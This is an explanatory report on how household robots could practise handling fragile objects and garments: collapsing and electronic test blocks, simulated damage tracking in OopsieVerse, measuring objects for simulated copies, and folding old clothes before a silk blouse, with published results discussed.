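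The ratio of breaking force to the least lifting force is a good measure of difficulty for a hand that adjusts its force to the load, as people's hands do, but it can mislead for a robot that squeezes everything equally hard. In Park and colleagues' figures, the egg breaks at about 12 times the least force that lifts it, and the plastic portion cup at about 130 times. By this measure the egg is much harder to handle, but a gripper that always uses 2 N typically leaves the egg intact and dents the cup. A practice block should therefore match the valued object in both weight and breaking force, not just in the ratio.

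### How people with artificial hands did

For each participant, Controzzi and colleagues calculated how often each block survived its seven trips, and fitted a curve to the results. In simplified notation, the curve is

p = A × (1 − e^(−(φ/φ₀)²)).

Here p is the probability of carrying a block across intact. A is the success rate with very sturdy blocks, where the curve flattens out. The other fitted number, φ₀, is the value of φ at which the person reaches 63% of A. The team uses φ₀ as the Fine Dexterity Index, and a low value means the person can handle fragile blocks.

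The Gross Dexterity Index combines success with speed:

(1 − b/20) × A,

where b is the person's fastest successful time for each robust block, in seconds, averaged over the six blocks. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Thirty people took the test with their artificial hand and again with their other hand. Thirty-five people without impairments took it with their dominant hand.

| Measure | Artificial hand | Same people's other hand | Controls |
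|---|---|---|---|
| Success with sturdy blocks (A) | 0.71 | 0.99 | Similar to the other hand |
| Fine Dexterity Index (lower is better) | 3.29 | 1.94 | About 1.5 |
| Transport time (b) | 4.99 s | 2.00 s | Similar to the other hand |
| Gross Dexterity Index (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

According to the formula, someone with the average values for the artificial hand would succeed in about 22% of attempts with a block that collapses at twice its weight, and someone with the average values for the other hand would succeed in about 65%. For a block that collapses at six times its weight, the figures are 68% and 99%.

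The two fitted numbers would also be useful for describing a robot. A high φ₀ suggests the hand habitually grips too firmly for fragile objects. A low A means it occasionally fails even when there is plenty of room for error. For an owner with a single good cup, those failures may matter more than a slightly firm grip.

Even for people, it is unclear what a good score means outside the laboratory. Neither index correlated with a questionnaire about daily activities or with a standard test in which people move 60 disks. Only transport time correlated with the disk test, and only moderately (0.47). Controzzi and colleagues partly expected this because neither of the other tests involves breakable objects, but they conclude that the link to daily activities still needs research. A robot's score on the blocks would also need to be checked against how well it handles real dishes.

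### A block that sounds an alarm instead of collapsing

The group in Pisa that designed the magnetic blocks also built an electronic version. Controzzi, Clemente and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Hand Function Trasporting Fragile Objects*, describe it as a 57 mm cube with force sensors, which signals a break with a sound, a light or a vibration. The cube inspired the Electronic Grip Gauge, which Buczak, Baum and colleagues present in *Disentangling Sensory and Motor Deficits of Fine Hand Function*.

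The gauge is a 3D-printed box, about 8 cm long, with a force sensor and an accelerometer inside. It sends its readings to a computer 100 times a second. Small lead weights bring it to anywhere between 132 g and 414 g. It has three modes:

- With no limit, it simply records how hard people grip when they move it as fast as they can.
- With a limit, it makes a sound when the grip force gets too high.
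- With continuous feedback, it also plays a tone that rises in pitch as the force approaches the limit.

Three volunteers with two healthy hands moved the gauge over a barrier with their own hand and, separately, with a prosthetic hand strapped to the forearm. The gauge weighed 414 g and "broke" at 11.2 N, or about 2.8 times its weight. Across all three modes, the prosthetic hand gripped with 93% more force than the natural hand and took almost four times as long.

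The break sound alone made no significant difference to the prosthetic hand, and about half of its grips went over the limit. With the rising tone, its grip force fell by 24% and the transfer time by 20%. These results come from only three people, but Adkins and colleagues later tested the gauge on 26 people with weakness on one side of the body and 26 healthy people of similar age. The weaker hands were slower, pressed too hard and broke the gauge more often. Continuous sound and light helped only some of them.

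For a robot, the two designs have different strengths:

| | Magnetic block | Electronic Grip Gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the limit | Fit other magnets or move them | Enter a new number |
| Sign of failure | The block collapses in the grip | A sound |
| Information about force | Only whether it passed the limit | A reading every hundredth of a second |
| After a failure | The parts have to go back into place | Ready for the next attempt |
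| Power | None needed to collapse | A battery that lasts about two hours |

The gauge seems more practical for long practice because nobody has to reset it. The magnetic block's advantage is that a robot can feel and see it fail. Neither gives the gradual warning that soft food does, so a robot couldn't learn to recognize that warning from either.

The accelerometer might also let the gauge simulate a break when the robot knocks it against a tap. Software could sound the alarm above a chosen acceleration. This would need faster electronics, because 100 readings a second could miss a hard knock.

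### Whether practice on the blocks improves later handling

*Improving internal model strength and performance of prosthetic hands using augmented feedback* (Shehata, Engels and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known result that seems to support practice on such blocks. Fourteen people without amputations controlled a robotic hand with their forearm muscles. They had ten seconds to carry the instrumented egg, which weighed about 180 g and "broke" at about 3.1 N, over a barrier.

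Seven of them did the whole series of exercises and tests twice, first using only sight and then with added sound through headphones. They carried the egg across unbroken in 37% of attempts without the sound and 65% with it. The other seven did everything twice without the sound and did not improve significantly. Shehata and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from the sound, not the extra practice.

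This is good evidence that the sound helps, but little evidence that practice carries over to other objects, because the sound stayed on during the test and the test used the same egg as the practice. The sound indicated how strongly participants' muscle signals were commanding each movement of the hand, including movements that the controller had suppressed. It didn't indicate grip force. The team proposes to study later whether people retain what they learned.

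In *When Less Is More*, a follow-up with 28 people, Engels, Shehata and colleagues (2019) compared four kinds of feedback, reusing the data from the first 14 people. They added short vibrations on the forearm when the hand touched, lifted, put down or released the egg. The success rate was 55% with vibration, 65% with sound and 70% with both. All three beat vision alone, but the differences among them could be due to chance.

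People who heard the continuous sound feedback kept correcting their force during each grasp, while those who felt only the vibrations settled into a nearly automatic grip that varied little. A robot could learn either approach, but the automatic grip is riskier when the next object has a different weight, unless the robot changes its force to match.

Other experiments suggest that people may come to depend on feedback. In *Repeated Training with Augmentative Vibrotactile Feedback Increases Object Manipulation Performance*, Stepp, An and Matsuoka (2012) trained ten people to handle a virtual object with vibrations that indicated force. They improved over repeated sessions, but did significantly worse in the eighth session, when the vibrations stopped. *Effect of Feedback during Virtual Training of Grip Force Control* (Bouwsema, van der Sluis and Bongers, 2014) came closer to testing whether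 training transfers to other tasks. Thirty-two people used a prosthesis simulator to train their grip force in a virtual ball-throwing game, then tried five different tasks. Their grip control improved only in tasks that gave them information about their performance.

Neither of these studies used collapsing blocks, so they can't settle the question. In the closest evidence, from tests with the blocks themselves, repetition alone did little. Controzzi and colleagues' controls took the Virtual Eggs Test four times over two weeks, and their results with fragile blocks stayed about the same, though they had little room to improve. Shehata and colleagues' second group didn't improve either, despite having plenty of room to, but seven people are too few to rule out a modest gain.

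### What a robot could do with them

A robot has an advantage over these participants because its designers can use the gauge's force readings to score its attempts without giving those readings to its policy, as Ikemura and colleagues did with simulated stress. Training could deduct more points the further the robot exceeded the limit, which would give it more information than a single break sound does. This proposal is untested and would work only if the robot's own sensors could distinguish a light grip from a firm one.

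The limit could also change as the robot improves. Zheng (2025), in *Adaptive Break Threshold Algorithm for Electronic Grip Gauge*, describes a version for people recovering from a stroke but gives no results. The software stores the highest grip force of each transfer and sets the limit at a proportion of their average, aiming for half of the transfers to end in a break. For a robot, starting with a high limit and lowering it gradually might prevent the avoidance that Huang and colleagues saw. The limit would need to stay above the force needed to hold the gauge.

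The prosthesis in *Haptic shared control improves neural efficiency during myoelectric prosthesis use* comes fairly close to a robot that learns its grip from a breakable object. The wearer first lifts the object for at least one second without dropping or breaking it. The controller stores the average grip force from that second and automatically closes the hand to the same force on later attempts.

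This method needs just one clean lift, but the stored force suits only that object. A 250 g cup with the same friction as an 80 g block would need roughly three times the force, and the robot still wouldn't know whether the cup could withstand that force. The blocks' flat, parallel sides also make it easy to find a place to grip, so a robot can't learn from them how to approach a curved cup with a handle.

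A first experiment could use raw eggs, which are cheap enough to break. Two policies would practise lifting the gauge at its lightest, 132 g, for the same number of attempts, but only one would lose points for gripping harder than 3 N. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, lifting the gauge takes about 1.3 N per finger, so that policy would have a workable but fairly narrow range between 1.3 N and 3 N. Both policies would then lift eggs, as would a gripper with a constant force of 2 N. If the policy trained with the limit broke fewer eggs than the one trained without it, practice on the gauge would have carried over. If the constant grip did just as well, an owner could skip the practice and set the gripper to 2 N for eggs.

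## Simulated household objects that record damage

The Electronic Grip Gauge can be reused immediately after each "break", but it is always the same plastic box. A simulated object can be shaped like a wine glass and break any number of times at no cost, and the software computes every force the robot applies to it. Most simulators do not model breakage, however. *OopsieVerse*, from a team at the University of Texas at Austin, adds damage to two existing simulators of household tasks, OmniGibson and RoboCasa. In a small test on a real arm, a policy trained with this damage information caused far fewer accidents than one trained without it.

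### How a simulated object loses health

DamageSim, the component that tracks damage, gives every object a health value that starts at 100 and reaches 0 when the object is completely damaged. An object with several rigid parts, such as a cabinet with a drawer, has a value for each part, and its overall health is the lowest of these. The robot also has a health value. Objects do not visibly crack, and a plate with 0 health still moves like an intact one.

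At each step of the simulation, DamageSim splits every contact force on the object into two components, one along the direction in which the object is accelerating and one at right angles to it. The sizes of the first components add up to F_∥, and those of the second to F_⊥. When a plate hits the floor, the blow stops it abruptly and counts mostly towards F_∥. An egg between two fingers barely accelerates, so a squeeze counts mostly towards F_⊥. The load on the object is

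load = α × F_∥ + β × F_⊥,

where α and β set how sensitive the object is to impacts and to steady pressure. The health it loses in that step is

d = Λ × max(0, load − E).

E is the threshold below which contact does no harm, and Λ is the number of points lost for each newton above it.

Heat and liquids damage objects in a similar way, but only in OmniGibson, which simulates both. An object loses health for every degree outside its safe temperature range and for every particle of liquid touching it beyond a set number. A laptop takes no damage from the first 20 particles of water, then loses 5 health points per step for each additional particle.

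The team's settings for some fragile household objects are listed below. All of them use α = 1 and β = 0.5, so an impact counts twice as much as steady pressure.

| Object | Threshold E, in newtons | Points lost per newton above it (Λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wine glass | 15 | 100 |
| Beer bottle | 15 | 100 |
| Vase | 30 | 10 |
| Plate | 50 | 10 |
| Wine bottle | 50 | 100 |
| Coffee cup | 150 | 1 |

If two fingers each squeeze the wine glass with a force F, the load is about 0.5 × 2F, or F. Damage therefore starts at about 15 N per finger, and at 16 N the glass loses all its health in a single step. The coffee cup is much sturdier, losing 10 points per step under a load of 160 N and lasting ten steps.

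The team set these numbers by hand. *OopsieVerse* describes them as a stand-in for unsafe handling, not as exact material properties, and advises users to start from a similar object and adjust. Some values look arbitrary. A real beer bottle is much sturdier than a wine glass, yet the two have the same threshold here.

The force a simulator records for an impact can also depend on its time step. The 250 g cup that fell 90 cm in an earlier example hits the floor with a momentum of about 1.05 newton-seconds. A simulator that stopped it within one 0.01-second step would record a force of 105 N, and the cup would be unharmed. With 0.002-second steps, the same fall would produce 525 N and destroy the cup. Real simulators handle contact in more complicated ways, but anyone who copies a damage threshold from one simulator to another should first test it with a few simulated drops.

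### Tasks with a damaging shortcut

OopsieBench, the set of tasks that comes with DamageSim, has 21 task designs. Some exist in both simulators, which brings the total to 32. The robot has to pick up an egg, put down a plate, carry dirty dishes to the sink, open doors and drawers, switch on appliances, pour water near a laptop or add wood to a burning fire. Most of the tasks have an easy solution that risks damage and a slower one that doesn't. In the plate experiment mentioned earlier, the robot without a damage penalty dropped the plate because that was the quickest way to get it to the counter.

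The team ran GR00T, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, on eight tasks without training it on them.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach a camera to a tripod | 8% | 4% | 71 |
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% | 34 |
| Pick up a scrubbing brush | 28% | 8% | 85 |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% | 8 |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% | 51 |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% | 41 |
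| Move an item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29 |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% | 0.2 |

On average, GR00T completed 60% of its attempts, and only 11% without damage. It therefore damaged something in about four out of five completed attempts. A second model, π0, completed 17.5% of its attempts on the four RoboCasa tasks (the last four in the table), and none of them without damage. (The paper gives 30 attempts per task, but all of GR00T's percentages are multiples of four, which fits 25 better.)

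These figures don't measure how often crockery would break. None of the eight tasks involves a cup or a plate, and in nearly all of them the team expected the robot to take some of the damage. Any loss of health also counted, however small. Still, Park and colleagues found a similar gap with eggs and other foods, using thresholds from material data.

The percentages for completed attempts exclude damage done in failed attempts, which an owner would also want to know about. GR00T did no damage in the 20% of attempts in which it got the item into the microwave, but the average health across all attempts was only 29, so the failed attempts must have averaged about 12.

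*Tabero* (2026) also criticises tests that count only success. Its models command force separately from position, which substantially reduced contact forces while success stayed high. Most of the policies described so far can adjust only the gripper's opening.

### Training on the careful recordings

Damage records can also improve a robot's training data. For five of the tasks, people steered a simulated robot and recorded 60 to 90 demonstrations per task. In half the recordings, the screen showed a health bar for each object and tinted damaged objects red, so the demonstrator could notice, for example, that a bottle had fallen behind the furniture, out of the camera's view.

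The team trained imitation policies on different subsets of these recordings. One subset, the health-filtered episodes, excluded every recording in which any object's health fell below 95. A milder filter removed only the moments that led to damage within the next eight steps. The team trained other policies on all the recordings, on only those with health bars, or on only those without.

In simulation, the policies trained on everything completed most tasks but often did damage. One such policy wiped a countertop successfully in every attempt, but only 35% of the attempts were safe, meaning that no object's health fell to 95 or below. Both filters and the health bars raised the share of safe completions considerably, with little loss in overall completions.

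The damage penalties used with the simulated block and the tofu can teach a policy to avoid touching fragile objects. Filtering does not have this problem, because the policy imitates careful successes and never loses points for contact. However, if most of the recordings are rough, filtering leaves few for training.

The team also used DamageSim for penalties when further training policies that had already learned the task by imitation. Safe completions rose from 20% to 100% when the robot moved a cup of water, and from 13% to 33% when it shelved a cereal box. The gripper stayed closed throughout the cup task, so the robot learned what path its arm should take but not how hard to hold the cup.

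### Pouring near a laptop and shelving beside glass bottles

The team ran policies from OmniGibson on a real arm without further training. One task was to pour at least 10 ml of water into a cup near a laptop, and the other was to put a cereal box on a shelf that also held glass bottles. Each task had two policies, one trained on the recordings made without health bars and one trained on the health-filtered episodes. The team ran each policy ten times. Real objects have no health value, so the team watched for visible accidents, such as water on the laptop or a toppled bottle.

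| Both tasks together, 20 attempts each | Without health information | Health-filtered episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 14 | 15 |
| Completed safely | 1 | 13 |
| Unsafe behaviour | 15 | 3 |

Unsafe behaviour fell from 75% to 15%, a drop of 60 percentage points, or 80%, though the paper calls it a 60% reduction. Such a large difference is very unlikely to be luck, even with 20 attempts. According to the *OopsieVerse* project page, the robot trained on filtered episodes poured further away from the laptop. It also made room for the cereal box by pushing a box of crackers instead of the bottles.

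Part of the improvement may have come from more careful demonstrators rather than from the filter, because the filtered set also drew on recordings made with health bars. The policies also received the objects' positions as numbers instead of having to find them in a camera image, which makes the task easier than it would be in a kitchen.

Even so, this is one of the few experiments in which a robot practised with breakable substitutes and then worked beside real fragile objects. The robot mainly carried over its choices of which route to take and which objects to push. Those choices don't require accurate damage thresholds, because it is better to push the crackers than the bottle whether the bottle breaks at 15 N or at 50 N. Grip force requires more accuracy, and the team tested egg lifting, the task that depends on it most, only in simulation.

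### Measuring an object to build its simulated copy

A robot can learn how hard to hold a particular cup from a simulated copy only if the copy has roughly the right weight, friction and breaking threshold. Several recent systems measure some of an object's properties by handling it.

Pfaff, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Real2Sim*, had a robot arm build the copy on its own. The robot picks up an object, turns it in front of a camera, changes its grip to reveal the hidden parts, and reconstructs the shape. For four YCB objects, the average error in shape was between 0.8 and 5.6 mm. The robot then moves the object along a path designed to reveal its weight, its centre of mass and its rotational inertia (how strongly it resists being turned). Sensors in the joints record the effort, and software works out the properties of the last part of the arm with and without the object. The difference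 belongs to the object:

m_object = m_(arm part + object) − m_(arm part).

The team tested this in 24 trials with an adjustable test object mounted directly on the arm, then once from start to finish with a 427 g 3D-printed mustard bottle.

| Property | Error, mounted test object | Error, printed bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 1.34% | 1.23% |
| Centre of mass | 2.15% | 6.33% |
| Rotational inertia | 42% | 359% |

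The mass is more than accurate enough. For the 250 g porcelain cup, which needs about 4.1 N per finger, a 1.3% error changes the required force by about 0.05 N. The large error in rotational inertia could matter if the robot swung a full jug, but probably wouldn't if it carried a cup slowly.

Friction is the bigger problem, and Pfaff and colleagues leave it to future work. If the simulated cup has a friction coefficient of 0.4 and the real one 0.3, the robot can learn that a grip of 3.1 N per finger is enough and will then drop the real cup.

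*PhyPush* (Fujii, Figueredo and colleagues, 2026) estimates an object's mass and friction from a single push. A heavier object slows the arm more on contact, and friction affects the speed at which the arm then pushes it along. A neural network trained on thousands of simulated pushes infers both properties from the arm's speed. For one version of the network, the normalized error in simulation (0 would be perfect) was 0.024 for mass and 0.054 for friction when both were within the training range, and about 0.15 for each when at least one was outside it. The training range for mass began at 200 g, so many wine glasses would be lighter than any object used in training.

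The team also pushed real objects in 47 combinations of object, weight and surface, and the versions trained with physical laws followed the true values more closely than the one trained on data alone. However, a push measures the object's friction against the table, which can be quite different from the friction against the robot's fingertips that the grip depends on.

Other systems use such measurements directly. *Real2Sim via Active Perception with Behavior Trees Automatically Generated by VLMs* (2026) describes a robot that lifts an object to weigh it, pushes it to estimate friction, and writes both values into a simulated copy. The robot in *D-REX* (2026) identifies an object's mass by interacting with it and then adapts its grip force to that mass. The robot in *PhysCaP* (2026) estimates stiffness by carefully squeezing an object and measuring how quickly the force rises as the fingers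 close. It sorts objects into only five levels, from ultra-soft to rigid, so porcelain and steel would presumably both be classed as rigid.

The method of Pfaff and colleagues puts a valued object at risk, because the robot has to turn the good cup over, grip it again and swing it about to prepare for handling it. Having a person do the measuring would be safer. In *ForceTwin* (2026), a person opens drawers and doors with a hand-held gripper that senses force, and software builds the simulated copy from the readings. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes fitting the stiffness of a plush toy to a single video of someone handling it.

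For a cup, an owner needs even less equipment. A kitchen scale gives the weight. To estimate friction, the owner can cover a board with the material of the robot's fingertips, place the cup on it and tilt the board slowly, with a cushion below. The friction coefficient is the tangent of the angle at which the cup starts to slide, so an angle of about 17 degrees means 0.3. Fujii and colleagues similarly used a sloping surface to check their robot's estimates.

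None of these methods measures the breaking threshold, since that would mean breaking the cup, but the simulation doesn't need the exact value. If holding the cup takes 4.1 N per finger, one could make its copy break at 6 N. A robot that learns to keep its grip between those forces won't crush any real cup that withstands at least 6 N. Varying the friction during training would guard against measurement error, but only within limits. At a coefficient of 0.2, holding the cup takes 6.1 N per finger, so no grip could hold the copy without breaking it, and a robot with a damage penalty might learn to avoid picking up cups.

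## Old clothes as practice for folding laundry

Most households own T-shirts that nobody would miss, and a laundry-folding robot can practise on these. With enough practice, robots fold ordinary T-shirts well, but they do worse on garments with an unfamiliar cut. Hardly anyone has measured the effect of an unfamiliar fabric, though fabric is much of the difference between an old cotton T-shirt and a silk blouse.

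### Why cloth is harder to match than a cup

Unlike a cup, a shirt changes shape whenever the robot moves it, and when it is crumpled, its folds hide most of it. *BiFold* (Barbany, Colomé and Torras, 2025) attributes the difficulty of folding to this self-occlusion, the complicated way cloth moves, and the variety of materials, shapes and textures.

Size and cut determine where the sleeves, hems and collar end up. Thickness affects whether the robot's fingers pick up one layer or two. A knitted T-shirt stretches when the robot pulls it, while most woven shirts barely lengthen along their threads. Friction acts between the cloth and the fingers, the cloth and the table, and one layer and the next.

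Bending stiffness determines how far an edge droops when the robot lifts it. In the usual test, someone slides a strip of fabric over the edge of a table until the tip hangs 41.5 degrees below the horizontal. Half the overhanging length is the bending length c, and the stiffness is

G = w × c³,

where w is the fabric's weight per unit of area. Suppose two fabrics weigh the same, but one reaches the angle with 4 cm hanging over the edge and the other with 3 cm. The first is (4/3)³, or about 2.4 times, as stiff. Such measurements are old. *Standardization of Cloth Objects and its Relevance in Robotic Manipulation* (2024) cites papers from 1930 on the friction of fabrics and on their "handle", meaning how they feel.

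Robotics researchers also have standard cloths, much as they have the YCB objects for grasping. The *Household Cloth Object Set* (2021) contains household cloths but no clothing. The cloths are 30 cm to 200 cm long and are for tasks such as folding, setting a table and making a bed. Some are the same size but differ in fabric, so a laboratory could use them to test the effect of fabric alone.

### Damage that a single trial seldom shows

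A folding robot can wear out a shirt over time, though it is unlikely to destroy one in a single attempt. A rough edge on the gripper can snag the fabric or pull out a thread and pucker the cloth around it. Repeated tugging can stretch a neckline, and grease from the robot or dust from the table can leave marks. *A Versatile Underactuated Robotic Hand for Cloth Manipulation* advises caution with grippers that hold cloth with needles, because they can damage it.

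No published study seems to have measured how much a folding robot wears out clothes. Researchers usually count neat folds instead. *FoldNet++* (2026) evaluates a simulated T-shirt by how close points such as the shoulders are to their target positions, and a real one by whether human experts find it tidy enough. A T-shirt with a pulled thread could pass both tests.

The scoring in *ALOE* (2026) comes closer to measuring gentleness. An attempt to fold a T-shirt fails if the robot shakes it repeatedly, grasps several layers at once or hits the table. These rules penalize some rough handling, but they still don't involve checking the T-shirt for damage.

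Training can also favour speed over care. Amin and colleagues used a reward that subtracts one point for every step and a large fixed amount for a failed attempt, so the fastest successful fold scores highest. Human raters judge the quality of each attempt before it counts as a success, but they could easily miss a slightly stretched neckline.

Twenty trials, a common number in this research, are too few to reveal occasional damage. If a robot pulled a thread once in every 200 folds, the chance of seeing no pulled threads in 20 trials would be 0.995²⁰, or about 90%. An owner who had the robot fold the same blouse every week would have a 23% chance of finding a pulled thread within a year. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100, a tester would need to see about 300 folds in a row without damage.

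Old clothes suit such a test well. An owner could mark two dots 30 cm apart on a T-shirt, let the robot fold it 300 times and measure the distance again. Nylon tights would be better for finding snags, because they catch on almost any rough edge. If an old pair doesn't snag in a few dozen folds, the gripper probably has no burrs that would catch on silk.

### A new look and a new cut

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ClothDojo*, tested separately how a new look and a new garment affect a robot's success, though only in simulation. They trained the π0.5 model on two tasks, flattening crumpled garments and folding flat ones, using nearly 4,000 successful recordings and about 400 garments for each. They then tested it on 100 of those garments and 100 new ones. A new look meant an unfamiliar garment texture, table, background and lighting. Each figure below comes from 400 attempts.

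| Garment and look | Folding | Flattening |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar garment, familiar look | 72.3% | 41.3% |
| Familiar garment, new look | 69.0% | 33.3% |
| New garment, familiar look | 47.8% | 23.5% |
| New garment, new look | 47.0% | 23.8% |

A new garment lowered success far more than a new look did, and the small drop in folding with a new look could be chance. But a smaller policy trained from scratch was much more sensitive to appearance. Its success at folding familiar garments fell from 16.8% to 5.0% when the look changed. This fits the earlier results with cups and blocks, where pretrained models also did better with new colours.

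The garments differed in length, width, sleeves and neckline all at once, so these figures do not separate the effect of size from that of cut. They also do not show the effect of stiffer or more slippery fabric.

Another of the team's experiments suggests why the robot has trouble with a new cut. The researchers coloured each simulated garment so that a spot's colour showed its position when the garment was laid out. A left cuff, for example, had roughly the same colour on every shirt. The colouring raised the success rate for flattening from 24.8% with plain white garments to 62.9%, but the rate for folding rose only from 55.1% to 57.6%. The robot apparently struggles to tell which part is which when a garment is crumpled. Old clothes should therefore have their collars, sleeves and openings in the same places as the good ones, and their colour matters less.

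*FoldBack* (2026) tested a robot on real garments from six categories. The researchers held back one garment from each category, trained the robot on the others and then had it fold the held-back garments. It succeeded in 66.7% of attempts on average, compared with 36.7% and 28.3% for two other methods. The robot had trained on other garments from the same categories, so the test is a fair model for moving from old T-shirts to a good T-shirt, but not from T-shirts to blouses.

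The garment's angle on the table also mattered. The *FoldBack* robot folded trousers in 80% of its attempts when they lay at the same angle as in the demonstrations, but in 60% when they were turned 20 to 30 degrees from it. With 15 attempts at each angle, the difference could be partly chance. Still, it is easy to put the old clothes down at a different angle each time.

One advantage of competitions is that the organisers choose the garments. *A Dataset and Benchmark for Robotic Cloth Unfolding Grasp Selection* (2025) describes a 2024 competition in which eleven teams' programs chose where a robot should grasp hanging cloth to unfold it. The organisers used four T-shirts and four towels, and left half of these garments out of the training data. Each team had 16 attempts, too few to rank similar programs reliably. According to *Vision-Based 6-DoF Grasp Pose Estimation for Robot Cloth Unfolding*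 (2026), one entrant's unchanged model later did better than it had in the competition, where technical problems had disqualified two of its 16 attempts.

Large pretrained models have the highest success rates on real laundry, but it is less clear how well they handle unfamiliar clothes. In *DeMaVLA*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had one model take shirts, skirts, trousers and towels out of a basket, spread them out and fold them. It succeeded in 92.5% of attempts overall and 75% of attempts with trousers. They used two sets of items for each task but do not say whether the robot had practised on them.

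Amin and colleagues trained their model on 11 types of laundry, from socks to sweaters, and measured its success on the button-up shirt, one of the hardest. Folding the shirt was the only main task in which the final model's success rate was below about 90%, and it is the result most relevant to a blouse.

In a later Physical Intelligence paper, *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) had a robot fold T-shirts although nobody had recorded any laundry folding with that type of robot. It succeeded in 80% of its attempts, about the same as experienced human operators trying the task on that robot for the first time (80.6%). This tested folding with an unfamiliar robot rather than an unfamiliar fabric. Ai and colleagues also admit that, with so much training data, it is hard to tell which tasks the model has never encountered. The owner of a household robot would likewise probably have no way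 of finding out whether it had practised on silk blouses.

### Whether more training repairs the loss

Training on corrections to a robot's mistakes helps with new garments, but does not seem to close the gap between new and familiar ones. For *ClothDojo*, a person took over from the simulated robot when it got stuck or made the garment worse, and finished the task. The team added about 200 of these corrections per task to the training data. The following results are for the version of the robot that could see the position colours.

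| Task and training | Familiar garments | New garments |
|---|---|---|
| Flattening, before corrections | 76.0% | 63.3% |
| Flattening, after corrections | 82.3% | 70.8% |
| Folding, before corrections | 64.2% | 53.6% |
| Folding, after corrections | 73.7% | 63.2% |

The corrections raised success on new garments by 7.5 points in flattening and 9.6 points in folding, even though none of the corrections involved those garments. Success on familiar garments rose by a similar amount, so new garments remained 10 to 12 points behind.

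Experiments on real robots also support practising recovery from mistakes. In *FoldNet*, Chen, Xiao and Wang (2025) taught a robot to fold four categories of clothing from 15,000 simulated demonstrations. It succeeded in 75% of real attempts, and adding demonstrations of recovering from failure had raised its success rate by 25%. In *Learning to Fold*, Larchenko (2026) also used human corrections in the system that won the simulation round of a 62-team folding competition and came second in the real-world final. He notes that he ran few controlled comparisons, so it is unclear how much the corrections contributed.

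None of these results shows whether a few demonstrations with the new blouse would be enough, which an owner would probably want to know. A simple test would be to measure success on an unfamiliar garment, record ten demonstrations with it, retrain the policy and measure again.

Learning by trial and error takes far more folds. To stop their robot from folding an orange T-shirt with the collar facing down, Amin and colleagues had it make 600 attempts, retrained it, then repeated the process. It then succeeded 97% of the time. At one fold a week, 1,200 attempts would take 23 years. That much handling could wear out a delicate garment even if no single fold damaged it, which is a good reason to practise on old clothes.

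### From a cotton T-shirt to a silk blouse

Suppose a robot has practised only on worn cotton T-shirts, and its owner now gives it a silk blouse with a collar, cuffs and buttons. Experiments have measured only some of the differences between these garments. The other entries in the table are inferences from how cloth behaves, and they assume the silk is thin, smooth and woven.

| Property | How the blouse differs | Likely error | Basis |
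|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Different colour, more shine | A few more failed attempts | Measured in simulation, but not for shine |
| Size and cut | Button front, collar and cuffs | The robot grips the wrong part or folds the blouse badly | Measured in simulation for new cuts in general |
| Thickness | Thinner | The fingers pick up two layers instead of one | Reasoned |
| Bending stiffness | Usually lower | Edges droop or curl away from where the robot expects them | Reasoned |
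| Weight | Lighter | Air resistance stops the blouse opening fully when the robot flings it out | Reasoned |
| Stretch | Much less | The robot pulls too hard | Reasoned |
| Friction | Usually lower | The blouse slides through the fingers, and finished folds slip apart | Reasoned |
| Resistance to snags | Lower | Contact that left no mark on cotton pulls a thread | Reasoned |

Stretch and friction probably matter most for the blouse's safety. A firm pinch rarely hurts cloth and the danger comes from pulling, so the grip window works differently from a cup's. As with the cup, two fingers can hold the cloth against a pull of at most 2μF.

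The robot may have no trouble just lifting the blouse. Suppose the T-shirt weighs 150 g and has a friction coefficient of 0.5 against the fingertips, while the blouse weighs 70 g and has a coefficient of 0.25. The robot then needs to grip the T-shirt with about 1.5 N per finger and the blouse with about 1.4 N, because the blouse is lighter but more slippery.

Pulling the cloth flat between two grippers is different. Suppose the knitted T-shirt resists with 1 N for each centimetre that the robot stretches it beyond taut, and the woven blouse with 20 N. During practice, the robot can easily learn to move its arms 1 cm too far apart, because the T-shirt simply gives. On the blouse, the same movement would build up 20 N. With 10 N on each finger, the blouse starts to slide at 2 × 0.25 × 10, or 5 N, and the fingertips drag across the silk. A tighter grip would stop the sliding but put more strain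 on the seams and threads. (All these values are illustrative, and a real blouse stretches more when the robot pulls it diagonally to the threads.)

The robot would do better to pull less, which it can learn only if some of its practice garments resist pulling. An old woven shirt would resist, and it has the collar, cuffs and buttons that a T-shirt lacks. A second-hand polyester blouse would be better still, because it is often thin and slippery too, and the best practice garment is a silk blouse with a stain that won't come out.

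Simulation can provide a variety of garment properties that would be hard to find in a wardrobe. In *RotateIt! Fast and Reliable Single-Arm Garment Unfolding via Online-Adaptive Dynamic Rotation* (2026), a robot learned to unfold five simulated garments while the researchers varied their size, mass, friction, stiffness and damping. They then tested it on eight unfamiliar real garments without retraining. An attempt succeeded once the garment was spread to at least 80% of its full area, so this test did not measure damage either.

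A slower robot might also be gentler. Instructions for π0.7 can include a speed and a quality score, because its training recordings are labelled with both. In tests, Ai and colleagues asked for the highest quality and a speed that only the fastest 15% of recordings reached. An owner could in principle ask for a slower speed with silk, but nobody seems to have tested whether this reduces damage.

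### Laundry robots in homes

Weave Robotics, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, sells Isaac 0, a stationary clothes-folding robot that costs about $8,000. Jungco (2026) reports in *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* that it folds common garments in 30 to 90 minutes, receives weekly software updates, and relies on remote specialists when it gets stuck. Each intervention lasts about five to ten seconds, according to the research firm Sacra.

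Hart's *This $7,999 robot will fold (some of) your laundry* reports that Isaac 0 can't handle large blankets, sheets or clothes that are inside out. Sacra also reports trouble with large sheets, but says the robot can turn many items the right way out, perhaps because of later updates. Sacra's list of suitable garments includes T-shirts, hoodies, sweaters and underwear, but no blouses. Neither account excludes delicate fabrics such as silk or lace, and Weave does not seem to have published a list of unsuitable fabrics or of the garments its robots practised on.

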